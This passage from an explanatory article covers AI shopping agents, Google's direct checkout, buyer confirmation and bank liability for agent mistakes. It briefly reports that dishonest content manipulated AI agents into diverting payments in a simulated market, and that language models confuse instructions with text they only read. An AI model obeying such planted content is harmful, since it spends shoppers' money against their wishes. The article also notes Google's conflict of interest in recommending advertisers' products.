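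Researchers have repeatedly found that dishonest content can mislead AI agents, including those that spend money. In Microsoft's simulated market, manipulation diverted all of one older model's payments. Newer models are harder to manipulate, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate the underlying weakness, because language models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

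In direct checkout, the shopper confirms the order herself, which removes the worst of this risk. If something misled the AI model into adding five jackets to the order, or one for $900, she would see it on the payment screen before paying. The model also can't send her payment to an unknown shop by itself, since only retailers that Google has approved can receive orders.

Confirming a purchase does not protect a shopper from the other dangers. She can carefully approve a jacket she chose because of a false description. She can also approve a purchase without reading the screen, which is more likely when her card and address are already filled in. A thief who controls her account can confirm purchases without her.

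Once Sophie has pressed the button to approve a purchase, she can't truthfully tell her bank that it was unauthorised, even if the AI model gave her bad advice. She has to rely instead on the rules about late delivery, missing information or misleading claims, and using them takes longer and requires more proof than reporting a stolen card.

This distinction will become harder to draw if Google lets agents buy without a final confirmation. Suppose Sophie tells an agent to spend up to $150 on a wool sweater and it buys an acrylic one for $140. She authorised the agent and the amount, but not that sweater. A signed record of her instructions, like those AP2 provides, would show that she had asked for wool. The Bank Act's $50 limit was designed for stolen cards, and it is unclear whether a bank would apply it to the agent's mistake.

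Owens proposes holding AI agents to the same standard as human agents, such as lawyers and estate agents, who must act in their client's interest and disclose conflicts. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a US bill that would impose a similar duty. Google would find this duty hard to meet because it sells advertising to the same retailers whose products its AI model recommends.
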